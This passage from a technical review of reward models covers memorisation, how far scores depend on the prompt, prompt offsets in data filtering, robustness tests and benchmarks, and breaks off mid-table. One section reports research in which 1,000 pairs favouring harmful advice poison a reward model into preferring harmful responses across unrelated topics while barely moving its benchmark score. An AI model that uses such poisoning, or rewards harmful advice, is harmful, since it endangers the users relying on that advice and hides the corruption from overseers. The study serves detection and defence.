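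$$\text{memorisation}=\mathbb{E}[p\mid\text{pair in training}]-\mathbb{E}[p\mid\text{pair held out}]$$

Suppose a team trains 25 reward models, 20 of them on data that includes the pair about candle wax. Those 20 give the annotator's choice an average probability of 0.90, and the other five give it 0.60, so the memorisation score is the difference, 0.30. A second pair gets 0.95 and 0.93, for a score of 0.02, because the models could predict it from the rest of the data. In a third pair, the annotator chose a curt reply over a detailed one, and the averages are 0.70 and 0.20, for a score of 0.50. The other comparisons led the models to predict the opposite choice, so the models trained on this pair had to learn it as an exception.

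*TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy in language models, explains why this comparison isolates what models learn from the example itself. Both groups of models train on the same kind of data, so whatever they learn about the example from the rest of the data cancels out. The drawback is that the comparison requires training many models, because estimates from only a few are noisy. If p has a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, the average of five held-out runs has a standard error of 0.09.

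### Fifty reward models and two datasets

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, July 2026) applied this measure to reward models, using two public datasets in which people chatted with language models and judged the responses themselves.

PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users in 38 countries. In the first turn of a conversation, users compared responses from up to four of 21 language models and rated each from 1 to 100. All later responses in the conversation came from the model whose response the user had rated highest. For the other dataset, Community Alignment, the team used 137,000 English pairs from about 770 users in India and the United States. Each time, the user picked the best of four responses, all written by the same Llama model.

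For each dataset, the team drew 25 training subsets and trained a reward model on each. Every user's comparisons were in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five, so held-out pairs always came from users the model hadn't trained on.

The team then looked for properties of the responses that predicted how well the reward models did. They used language tools and other language models to annotate each response with 84 features, which covered length, complexity, emotional tone, politeness, how human the response sounded, and behaviours such as refusing or adding a disclaimer. They also added information from the datasets, such as who the user was and which model wrote the response. They trained a small neural network to predict the reward models' results on each pair from the differences between its two responses, then used a standard attribution method to estimate how much each feature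 contributed to the prediction.

In the table, a larger number means that a group of features had more influence on the prediction.

| Dataset | Features | Pair in training | Pair held out | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Which model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| PRISM | Gap between the user's ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| PRISM | Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
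| PRISM | Compliance, refusals and disclaimers | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Community | Strength of users' preference | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Community | User's background | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Community | Length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The models predicted most pairs well whether or not they had trained on them, so these pairs needed little memorisation. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on Community, but these are associations and don't establish what caused a model to memorise a pair.

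### Memorisation spent on easy pairs

On PRISM, the wider the gap between a user's two ratings, the better the reward models fitted the pair after training on it. On held-out pairs, the gap made hardly any difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues regard this as a misuse of the model's capacity, because a reward model would ideally handle the obvious cases with general rules and memorise the subtle or controversial ones.

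Some of the pattern may come from the loss the team used for PRISM and not from reward models in general. Following the recipe for Meta's Llama 2, the loss included the size of the rating gap, which Meta's developers had found helps with clear-cut pairs and hurts with close ones.

The loss for Community didn't include a gap, because users there picked a favourite without rating the responses. The team estimated the strength of preference from cases where several users had judged the same responses. But if two users disagree about a pair, the model gets the same input with opposite labels. It can't fit both, however much it memorises, because the probabilities it gives to the two labels must add up to 1. Pairs on which users agree will therefore look better learned.

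"Easy" here also means easy for the user. If the reward models can't predict held-out pairs any better when the user had a strong preference, those pairs evidently weren't easy for the models.

### Memorised quirks of the dataset

The identity of the model that wrote each response was the best predictor of memorisation on PRISM. The reward models weren't given these identities, but they could detect each language model's style. They learned to favour responses from certain language models, and their ranking of these models was close to the ranking by users' average ratings. When users preferred a response from an unpopular model, reward models that hadn't trained on the pair did much worse than usual. Those that had trained on it did only moderately worse, because they had memorised these exceptions to the ranking.

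Within PRISM, the writer's style is a real clue to quality, because better language models do write better responses. But style misleads a reward model when a new language model writes well in an unfamiliar style, or badly in a familiar one. The problem isn't limited to small experimental reward models. *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, also found biases towards the styles of particular models in five strong reward models.

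In Community, where a single model wrote all the responses, the users' backgrounds mattered more. Held-out accuracy was much lower for users with no more than a secondary education, so their pairs had high memorisation scores. The team found no difference in these users' command of English or choice of topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators had aimed at less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised this trait through the users' prompts and preferences. But inconsistent labels would also produce high memorisation scores, because a model can memorise arbitrary choices that it couldn't predict, so the score doesn't distinguish unusual preferences from careless labelling.

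### Simple rules applied too widely

Length and complexity had more than twice as much influence on the reward models' predictions for held-out pairs as for training pairs in PRISM, and twice as much in Community. The models had learned that longer, more complex responses usually win, and they relied on this for pairs they had not memorised. They could memorise training pairs in which the shorter response won. Similarly, the models readily predicted that users would prefer responses that complied with their requests, but had to memorise the cases in which a refusal won.

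The team checked this without choosing a list of features in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks data down into a small number of recurring features, on the differences between the two responses' hidden states. A language model then described each feature. On PRISM, pairs that the reward models predicted well even when held out of training tended to have long, neutral, compliant winning responses. Pairs that they got right only after training on them tended to have brief winners, sometimes a single word. Pairs with middling results in both cases often concerned divisive political topics, on which users might reasonably disagree. The features for Community were harder to tell apart, probably because one model had written all the responses.

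### How far the memorisation results extend

The reward models in the main experiment were small, built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The team used low-rank adaptation, training about 2% as many weights as the model contains. Earlier research generally finds that this method leads to less memorisation than full fine-tuning, so a fully fine-tuned model of the same size might memorise more.

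The team also trained for three epochs to make memorisation easier to study, although held-out accuracy was best after one. It then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. A developer who stops after one epoch should therefore expect less memorisation than the study found.

To check whether model size affected the results, Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. They included each pair in eight training runs and held it out of two. The memorisation scores correlated strongly with those from the smaller model, and the same groups of features mattered most. The larger model memorised slightly more but was hardly any better on held-out pairs. They don't extend their conclusions to models above 10 billion parameters.

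### What preference training adds

The two lines of work suggest that preference training adjusts the base model's existing tendency to rank some responses above others, adds some fairly simple rules that hold across many comparisons, and stores exceptions to those rules. On a new prompt, the reward model still has that tendency and the rules, but the exceptions are mostly useless. This would explain why extra epochs improved the fit to the training pairs but made predictions for new users slightly worse.

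The results can't be combined much further than that. Counterfactual memorisation measures the difference between models that trained on a pair and models that didn't. These models all start from the same base model, so the method can't detect what they inherit from it. The preference for longer responses, for example, could come from the comparisons, from the base model or from both. The token search can show that a base model's leaning remained after training, but not which comparisons weakened it or which ones the model memorised.

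They also examine very different responses. On PRISM, the reward models had to memorise cases where their general rules failed, including those where a one-word response won. If the comparisons offer little guidance about such short responses, a search of only one-word answers may exaggerate the base model's influence.

Training reward models from several base models on the same 25 subsets could separate the effects of pretraining from those of the comparisons. If Llama-based and Gemma-based models made different errors on the same held-out conversations, the base model would be the likely cause. The comparisons would be the likely cause if the models made the same errors and those errors changed with the training data.

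## How much the score depends on the prompt

A reward model receives the prompt along with the response, but its training doesn't force it to use the prompt. Some of the rules that Verhoeven and colleagues found, such as favouring longer and more complex responses, depend only on the response. A reward model that used only such rules would rank two responses the same way whatever the user had asked.

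### Fitting comparisons from the responses alone

The ice response is better than the essay on stains when the user asks about candle wax on a tablecloth. If the user had asked about red wine on a wool coat, the essay would probably be better, because it at least covers other stains. A reward model has to use the prompt to get both cases right, but the training data contain only the first. Most responses in a preference dataset appear under a single prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that the loss therefore falls whenever the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows, even if that gap has nothing to do with the prompt.

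Both responses in a pair are also usually on topic, so relevance seldom decides which one wins. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RRM* that if 80% of the chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. Testing on held-out pairs with the same imbalance won't reveal this shortcut.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

Mao and colleagues divide the score gap between two responses into a prompt-free part, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part, which depends on the prompt and the responses together:

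$$\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)=\Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2)+\Delta r_{\text{related}}(x,y_1,y_2)$$

They define the prompt-free gap as the number c that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)-c)\big]=\tfrac12$$

Subtracting the prompt-free gap, c, from the score gap under each prompt makes each response's probability of being preferred average one half across prompts. Suppose the ice response scores 3 points higher than the essay under the tablecloth prompt and 1 point higher under another prompt, and the two prompts have equal weight. Subtracting 2 leaves gaps of +1 and −1, which give the ice response probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. These average one half, so the prompt-free gap is 2, and the prompt-related gap is +1 for the tablecloth prompt and −1 for the other.

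The left side of the equation always falls as c rises, so a binary search can find c without training another model. The search tries the midpoint of a range, keeps the half that contains c, and repeats.

The definition comes from information theory. The team required that the prompt-related preference carry no information about the prompt-free one. Some useless splits also meet this requirement, such as one where the prompt-related gap is infinite for every pair, so they also maximised the information in the prompt-related preference. They proved that the equation above gives the best solution.

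Averaging each response's score over prompts would be simpler, but a few extreme scores could dominate the result. In the paper's example, one response scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0 on that 0.1% and 1 everywhere else. The first averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, although the second scores higher on 99.9% of prompts. The equation puts the second response ahead by about 1, because the logistic function limits how much any one prompt can affect the result.

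The result depends on how much weight each prompt gets. Ideally, a prompt's weight would reflect how likely it is to have produced these two responses, but this can't be computed for most public datasets. The team instead gives the pair's own prompt a fixed weight and divides the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. If that prompt had all the weight, the whole gap would count as prompt-free. The size of the prompt-free part therefore depends partly on the fixed weight, and it is more useful for comparing pairs than for measuring how far a model ignores prompts.

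### Swapping the prompt

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, on response pairs from two datasets in its training data. When they replaced a pair's prompt with others from the same dataset, the gaps between the two responses' scores still centred on the original gap.

The score a reward model gives a single response depends on the prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored each response in HelpSteer2's validation set under its own prompt and under four random wrong ones. The wrong prompts lowered Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's scores by an average of 3.2 standard deviations, and 99% of responses scored highest under their own prompt, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The Tulu 3 reward model was less sensitive, with a drop of 1.1 standard deviations and 88% of responses scoring highest under their own prompt.

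Both results can be true. Neither response in a pair answers the wrong prompt, so both scores fall, but the gap between them can stay the same. If the ice response falls from 1.2 to −2.0 and the essay from 0.4 to −2.8, the gap is still 0.8.

A score gap that stays the same across prompts isn't always a mistake. A response full of false statements should lose to an accurate one under almost any prompt. The gap should change when the new prompt makes the other response more useful, as with the wine on the coat. Random prompts rarely test this, because both responses are usually useless for them. QRM had also trained on the test pairs, so it may have memorised some of their rankings.

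### Deleting the question from a mathematics problem

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that judge mathematical solutions need to see the question. Some of the models, called outcome models, judge the solution as a whole, and others, called process models, judge it step by step. Both kinds learned from labels that mark solutions as correct or incorrect, not from human preferences, so the results may not carry over to preference models.

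The team had a language model write several solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier scored highest. They then repeated the selection with the question deleted from the verifier's input, and again with the question replaced by one from a different problem. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks. The team tested the Skywork verifiers on 16 solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the Llama verifiers on 8 per problem from a 1-billion-parameter general model.

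| Verifier | No verifier | Full input | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama process model, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The Skywork verifiers improved the average by only 2 to 3 points, and deleting the question reduced that gain by at most 0.4 points. Such a small gain leaves little room to detect a loss. The Llama verifiers helped more, and deleting the question reduced the gain by 29% for the outcome model and 23% for the process model. Replacing the question with a wrong one did more harm than deleting it, and the Llama verifiers then chose worse solutions than the language model produced without any selection.

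Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the questions with random ones. This changed the smaller Skywork model's scores more than deleting or swapping the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They measured only how much the scores changed, not whether the verifier then chose different solutions.

They conclude that reward models check whether a text is consistent and don't really understand the problem. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. A written solution usually repeats the numbers from the question, so a verifier can spot an arithmetic slip without seeing the question. When the question's numbers change, the old solution is wrong, and a good verifier's score should change too. The results suggest that these verifiers would struggle to catch a solution that is correct in itself but answers a slightly different question,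 although the team didn't test this directly.

### Adding responses from other prompts

Liu and colleagues tried to make the score depend more on the prompt by changing the training data. They started from a causal model in which an annotator's label can depend both on how well each response serves the prompt and on artifacts, which are properties of the responses that have nothing to do with the prompt. Ordinary preference data can't always separate these two influences. If the more useful response is always longer, for instance, no amount of such data can show whether length itself affects the label.

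Their method, robust reward model training, combines each example with two others drawn at random. This gives one prompt and six responses, of which two belong to the prompt and four don't. Besides the original comparison, there are 14 possible pairs:

- In eight pairs, one response belongs to the prompt and the other doesn't. The one that belongs wins, even if annotators had rejected it in its original pair.
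- In six pairs, neither response belongs to the prompt, and the label is a tie.

Each response wins four of these new comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. A reward model whose scores depended only on the response should therefore get about half of the comparisons right, regardless of the responses' length or formatting.

Most of the new pairs were too easy to be useful, so the team scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which the model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these pairs increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Their own reward model, built on Gemma 2 9B, takes both responses as input and predicts which is better, so it doesn't have a scalar head.

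| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | With added responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| Chat Hard | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| Safety | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| Reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Average | 80.6 | 84.2 |

The largest gain was on Chat Hard, which contains deliberately tricky comparisons. The Reasoning score fell by four points. The team suggests that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain why the score didn't rise but not why it fell.

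The effect on selecting responses was larger. Each reward model chose the best of 64 responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares responses with GPT-4's. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, while the average response shrank from 2,992 characters to 1,770. For policies trained with DPO on pairs labelled by the reward models, the adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Leaving out the ties lowered this only to 51.7%, so most of the benefit came from the pairs with a winner.

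In another test, the team planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, then retrained both kinds of reward model. At test time, they added the same phrase to some candidate responses at random. The ordinary model chose responses with the phrase more often than the robust one did.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also describes the method as effective, and Mao and colleagues found that it raised the RewardBench accuracy of a Llama 3 8B reward model with a scalar head from 72% to 77%. But the added pairs mainly teach a model to recognise off-topic responses and to stop relying on artifacts. They include few cases where a detail in the prompt should reverse the ranking of two relevant responses, which is where ignoring the prompt does the most harm.

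### Training less on prompt-free preferences

Mao and colleagues keep the original pairs but change how often the model trains on them. For each sampled pair, they compute the prompt-free gap in favour of the chosen response. If the gap is below a moving threshold, the model trains on the pair. Otherwise the pair goes back into the dataset for later, up to a limited number of times.

Training on a pair is useful when the prompt-free gap favours the rejected response, because it either weakens that bias or strengthens the prompt-related preference. When the gap strongly favours the chosen response, the model may already rank the pair correctly for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and more training could make it rely on those reasons more.

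The first tests of the new method used a reward model with 1 billion parameters and two artificial datasets made from SHP, a collection of preferences taken from votes on Reddit. In the first dataset, the longer response was the preferred one in 80% of pairs. Ordinary training gave a RewardBench average of 50.6%, and the new method gave 55.8%. Random guessing gets 50%, so the ordinary model had learned almost nothing that carried over to the benchmark, and the improved one was still weak.

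The second dataset added copies of half of the pairs, with the labels reversed and a sentence in the prompt to justify the reversal. If the originally chosen response was longer, for example, the new prompt asked for a response "as short as possible". A model that ignores the prompt gets the same two responses with opposite labels and can't fit both. Ordinary training on the original pairs alone gave an average of 52.0%. With the reversed copies added, the average was 46.4% with ordinary training and 51.6% with the new method. The new method reversed most of the drop, but it also trained more on the original pairs and less on the reversed ones, so part of the recovery may come from avoiding the reversed pairs rather than from learning to follow the added sentence.

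On 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, the new method raised the RewardBench average from 72% to 82% with Llama 3 8B and from 66% to 75% with Mistral 7B. Liu and colleagues' method reached 77% with Llama and 70% with Mistral on the same data. In a test with reward models trained on SHP, the new method raised the length-adjusted win rate for the best of 32 responses from 35.8% to 44.7%.

The team advises against discarding the prompt-free part and using only the prompt-related part as the score, because a real reward model need not be a simple sum of the two. The computed parts may therefore be inaccurate. Some prompt-free preferences, such as a preference for accurate statements, are also worth keeping.

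### When responses to different prompts compete

So far, every comparison has been between responses to the same prompt. Developers also use reward models to filter whole datasets, for instance by keeping the 30% of responses with the highest scores. The prompt offset, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain, then affects which responses they keep.

Suppose the two responses to prompt A score 2.0 and 1.0, and the two responses to prompt B score 0.5 and −0.5. A developer who keeps the top two responses keeps both of A's. Adding 3 to B's scores makes them 3.5 and 2.5. This doesn't change the order of the responses to each prompt or the gap between their scores, so pair accuracy, the loss and every best-of-n choice stay the same. But the developer now keeps both of B's responses instead of A's.

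The offset also cancels in reinforcement learning when the algorithm subtracts the average score of a prompt's responses from the score of each one. It matters when a developer ranks responses to different prompts together or sets the same minimum score for every prompt.

### How much scores vary between prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in scores is between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2's validation set, this share was 34% to 64% for six public reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For human ratings of the same responses, it was −1%, which is effectively zero because such estimates can fall slightly below zero. The reward models gave some prompts' responses much higher scores than others, although people's average ratings differed little between prompts.

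Subtracting each prompt's average score before filtering therefore seems sensible. One test of this used 378 prompts from the original HelpSteer dataset, with four responses each. Each prompt's average was estimated from the scores of twelve separate responses written by two small language models. After this average was subtracted, the top 30% of the HelpSteer responses (454) were kept. If the method works, these should have high human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4.

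Subtracting the averages made the selection worse for all six models. With the original scores, the selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The subtraction lowered the models' average ratings by 0.07 to 0.33. The rating fell most for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, where half of the selected responses changed. The dropped responses had an average rating of 3.31, and their replacements averaged 2.65. Selection also got worse for all six models on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, and for most of them on a set of news summaries.

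### Why subtracting the averages can hurt

The two findings come from different datasets. On HelpSteer, 26% of the variation in human ratings is between prompts, so some prompts really have better responses than others. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes this information. If all four responses to an easy question are excellent and all four to a hard one are poor, a developer who wants good responses should keep the first four. After the subtraction, the best poor response may score as high as the best excellent one.

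The share of variation between prompts also doesn't show whether the differences are correct. In the example with prompts A and B, the average scores are 1.5 and 0 before the change and 1.5 and 3 afterwards. The averages differ by 1.5 both times, so the usual estimate of the share stays at 64%, even though the selected responses are completely different. If people prefer A's responses, the scores are useful before the change but harmful after it.

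On HelpSteer, the reward models' average scores for prompts correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. Prompts whose responses people rated higher therefore tended to get higher scores, even if the scores vary too much between prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, responses to the same original prompt still had similar scores, but the correlation with human ratings fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Much of the variation between prompts therefore comes from similarities among the responses, but the part that agrees with human ratings depends on the actual prompt.

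### Why the most accurate model selected a worse set

Human ratings can teach a reward model how good a prompt's responses are overall. Let e be the difference between a response's score and its rating, and ē the average of these errors over the prompt's n responses. The squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2=\frac1n\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+\bar e^2$$

The first part measures errors in the gaps between the responses' scores, and the second measures the error in their average score. If two responses have ratings of 4 and 3 but scores of 2 and 1, both errors are −2. The first part is 0 because the gap is right, and the second is (−2)² = 4.

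Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same reward model on HelpSteer. One used both parts of the loss, one shuffled the average ratings in the second part between prompts, and one left the second part out. With a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, the version without the second part had the highest pair accuracy, at 76.1%, against 75.3% for the version with correct averages. But when each version was used to select the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts, the responses selected with correct averages were rated 0.12 points higher on average than those selected without the second part, and 0.11 points higher than those selected with shuffled averages. The same pattern appeared with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the correct averages gave the better selection in all five repetitions at both sizes.

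The version without the second part was trained only to get the score gaps within each prompt right, which is what pair accuracy measures. Its training didn't limit the prompt offsets, and errors in them don't affect pair accuracy. A model can therefore have slightly higher pair accuracy but make a worse selection from the whole pool.

For the six public models, the offsets mattered far more than the rankings within prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated that taking the ideal number of responses from each prompt, while keeping the model's ranking within it, could improve each selection by 0.36 to 0.48 rating points. Correcting the rankings as well would add only about 0.04 to 0.06. These figures probably overstate what a better reward model could achieve, because only one annotator rated each response and no model could predict all the noise in those ratings.

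It isn't clear how much the next model benefits from better data selection. In a preliminary test, the two researchers used DPO to train one policy on data selected with the original scores and another on data selected after subtracting the averages. The two datasets differed considerably, but the language models that judged the results preferred neither policy. Both policies won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the model they started from, so the training may have been too weak to reveal a difference between the datasets.

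## Accuracy on new prompts, new responses and new preferences

Few researchers have varied prompts, responses and standards of judgement separately to find out which change reduces a reward model's accuracy the most. One of the best-controlled attempts is from 2023.

### Translating the prompt or the response

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a small reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had made from DeBERTa, an older language model. The reward model scored summaries, with the source text as the prompt and the summary as the response. The team machine-translated the prompt, the response or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

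| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses cost 6.6 points of accuracy, and translating the prompts only 2.0. Part of the larger loss may be the translator's fault. If it garbles the better summary, the original label may no longer be right, whereas a garbled prompt doesn't change which English summary is better. (A later survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), attributes the 65.7% to random word changes, but it comes from the translated summaries.)

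In a second test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words with increasing probability. Changing the responses again lowered accuracy more than changing the prompts. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the team expected. A model could produce this result either because it is robust to new prompts or because it barely uses the prompt. Mao and colleagues later found that score gaps often remain when the prompt is changed, which is consistent with the second explanation.

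The reward model became overconfident when the responses were lightly scrambled, because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. When they were heavily scrambled, its confidence collapsed too, and it was better calibrated than on the original text. Its confidence was therefore least reliable on slightly unusual text, which is also the kind of text a policy writes as it begins to drift from its starting point.

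LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the two scores alone, using −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂), which is high when both scores are low. This measure was higher for a pair with translated responses than for an English pair 73% of the time, and higher for a pair with a translated prompt 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Adding a constant to both scores changes the measure but not the Bradley–Terry loss, so training doesn't guarantee that the measure will work for another reward model.

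Newer and larger models have the same weakness. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on chat data, and both kinds lost accuracy when the wording of the responses changed.

### Rewritten prompts on which reward models disagree

Public benchmarks become less reliable over time because developers can train on their prompts or tune to them. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore rewrote prompts from six public tests into harder variants and collected responses from a pool of 20 language models. They rescaled the scores of ten reward models to run from 0 to 1. For every two reward models, they selected the pairs of responses whose score gap differed most between the two models, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response in each pair was better.

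The older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the published RewardBench 2 scores, came last with 24.9%.

The ten agreement rates average 49.9%, about what you'd get if two reward models disagreed on every selected pair and only one could be right. A model can be right about nearly all ordinary pairs and still be wrong about most of these, so 24.9% should not be read as an accuracy. The rescaling may also affect the results. If a model gives a few extreme scores, they stretch its range and shrink all its other gaps, so the method will tend to select the pairs with the largest gaps under the other model. The DeBERTa model from 2023 finished ahead of two of the Skywork-V2 models, which is hard to reconcile with any other test of them. Luo and colleagues' method looks more useful for finding failures than for ranking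 reward models.

### A harmful preference that spreads to new topics

Puri and Prakash taught a reward model harmful preferences and measured how far they spread to new prompts. They built on a 2025 finding by Jan Betley and colleagues, known as emergent misalignment, that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehave in unrelated conversations. They used test pairs to measure how the effect varied by topic in the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, both after training on 1,000 pairs that favoured harmful medical or financial advice and after the control run on politeness.

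The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model scored the harmful response higher. Before this training, the figure was zero for every topic.

| Topic of the test pairs | Politeness control | Harmful medical training | Harmful financial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 22 | 99 | 97 |
| Financial | 3 | 83 | 100 |
| Home safety | 11 | 100 | 100 |
| Legal | 13 | 97 | 100 |
| Sports | 10 | 95 | 98 |
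| Career | 9 | 86 | 98 |
| Technology and security | 6 | 86 | 98 |
| Relationships | 2 | 55 | 90 |

Over the seven topics outside the training data, the averages were 86.0% after medical training and 97.3% after financial training. The reward model carried the preference over to new prompts very well, as reward models are supposed to. But preferences learned from bad labels carry over just as well, and the average score on RewardBench 2 fell by only about 5 points, which was little sign of the problem.

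The politeness control is imperfect, since it raised the preference for harmful advice to 9.5% overall. Puri and Prakash point out that the politer responses were also vaguer, and that the harmful responses in the test tended to be more reassuring, so the control may have learned to favour reassurance.

The preference spread less to open-ended questions. On 800 pairs built around eight questions from Betley and colleagues' work, the original model preferred the harmful response 0.5% of the time. The share rose to 16.9% after medical training and 36.9% after financial training, and fell to 0.1% in the control. It also varied widely by question. After financial training it was 90% for a question about a husband, 68% for one about making a quick buck and 3% for one about historical figures. The questions affected were mostly those that ask for practical advice. The model therefore seems to have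 learned something closer to "prefer bad advice" than to "prefer harm". Puri and Prakash interpret the small drop in its safety score the same way.

### A turn of a few degrees

The geometry helps to explain why 1,000 pairs could undo training on 26 million. The score, a dot product of the scalar head w and the hidden state h, can also be written as

$$r=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\alpha$$

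where α is the angle between the two vectors. An angle below 90° gives a positive score. In the original Llama-based model, the average hidden state for sound advice was 77.9° from the scalar head and the one for harmful advice 92.8°, a difference of 14.9°.

Narrow training closed most of that difference regardless of the labels. After ten of the 63 updates on harmful data, the difference had shrunk by about 70%, but the model still preferred the harmful response in only 3% to 8% of pairs. By the end of training the order had reversed, with harmful advice 1.1° to 1.4° closer to the scalar head than sound advice. In the politeness control, sound advice was still 1.2° closer. When the two kinds of response are this close together, a very small rotation is enough to reverse their scores.

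Puri and Prakash don't show that the shrinkage has to come first. Testing that would take a training run that keeps the original score gaps from shrinking. They also ran most settings only once, tested only two reward models, both from Skywork, and did not train a policy against the altered scores.

DPO training on the same pairs raised the underlying Llama model's preference for harmful responses from 24.8% to at most 71.2%, and the underlying Qwen model's from 22.5% to about 31%. Every reward model trained on these pairs exceeded 87%. The comparison is rough because the language models' preferences were calculated from the average likelihood of the tokens in each response. Still, a reward model that anyone can download and fine-tune appears easier to corrupt than the assistant it was built from.

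### Preferences stated in the prompt

The simplest kind of new preference is one that the user states in the prompt. *RMGAP* tests reward models on such preferences with 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four versions of the prompt, each best suited to a different response. One task asks what armed robbery is. A terse, formal response best fits a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, chatty one best fits a request for an explanation to use at a safety workshop for teenagers. Each version also has two paraphrases, which brings the total to 13,164 prompts.

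Each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time. Unlike random prompt swaps, the benchmark therefore includes a prompt that should reverse the ranking. The last column below shows how often all three wordings of a prompt produced the same ranking of the four responses.

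| Reward model | How it scores | Pair accuracy | Best of four | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar head | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Ranks all four in writing | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranks all four in writing | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probability of a verdict token | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Rates each in writing | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
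| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rates each in writing | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

The leading models clearly use the prompt, but they choose the wrong response about half the time. Their rankings also often change when the same request is paraphrased. Even the Skywork model changed its ranking in 42% of cases, and the large judges that ranked all four responses at once changed theirs in more than 80%.

A reward model that ignored the prompt would score 100% on consistency, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model judges responses accurately. The measure also penalises any change in the order, including a swap between third and fourth place that would not affect which response a developer keeps. The low accuracy of judges that rate each response separately may be partly due to ties, which the benchmark counts as errors. That would explain why one 7-billion-parameter judge scored 43.8% on pairs,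 which is worse than guessing.

On *RMGAP*, scalar models scored highest on chat and safety, at about 73%, and lowest on reasoning, at 65.9%. All the responses to a reasoning task are correct, so the model has to choose between styles of proof or code, which have less room to differ. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and people checked a fifth of the tasks. No users said which response they wanted, so *RMGAP* measures how well a reward model matches a style to a description of it, but real users often don't describe their preferences.

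### Moving to another dataset

Unstated preferences change when the annotators or their instructions change. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others meant to capture the same broad quality. The table shows pair accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on three helpfulness datasets, using each dataset's own labels.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
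|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
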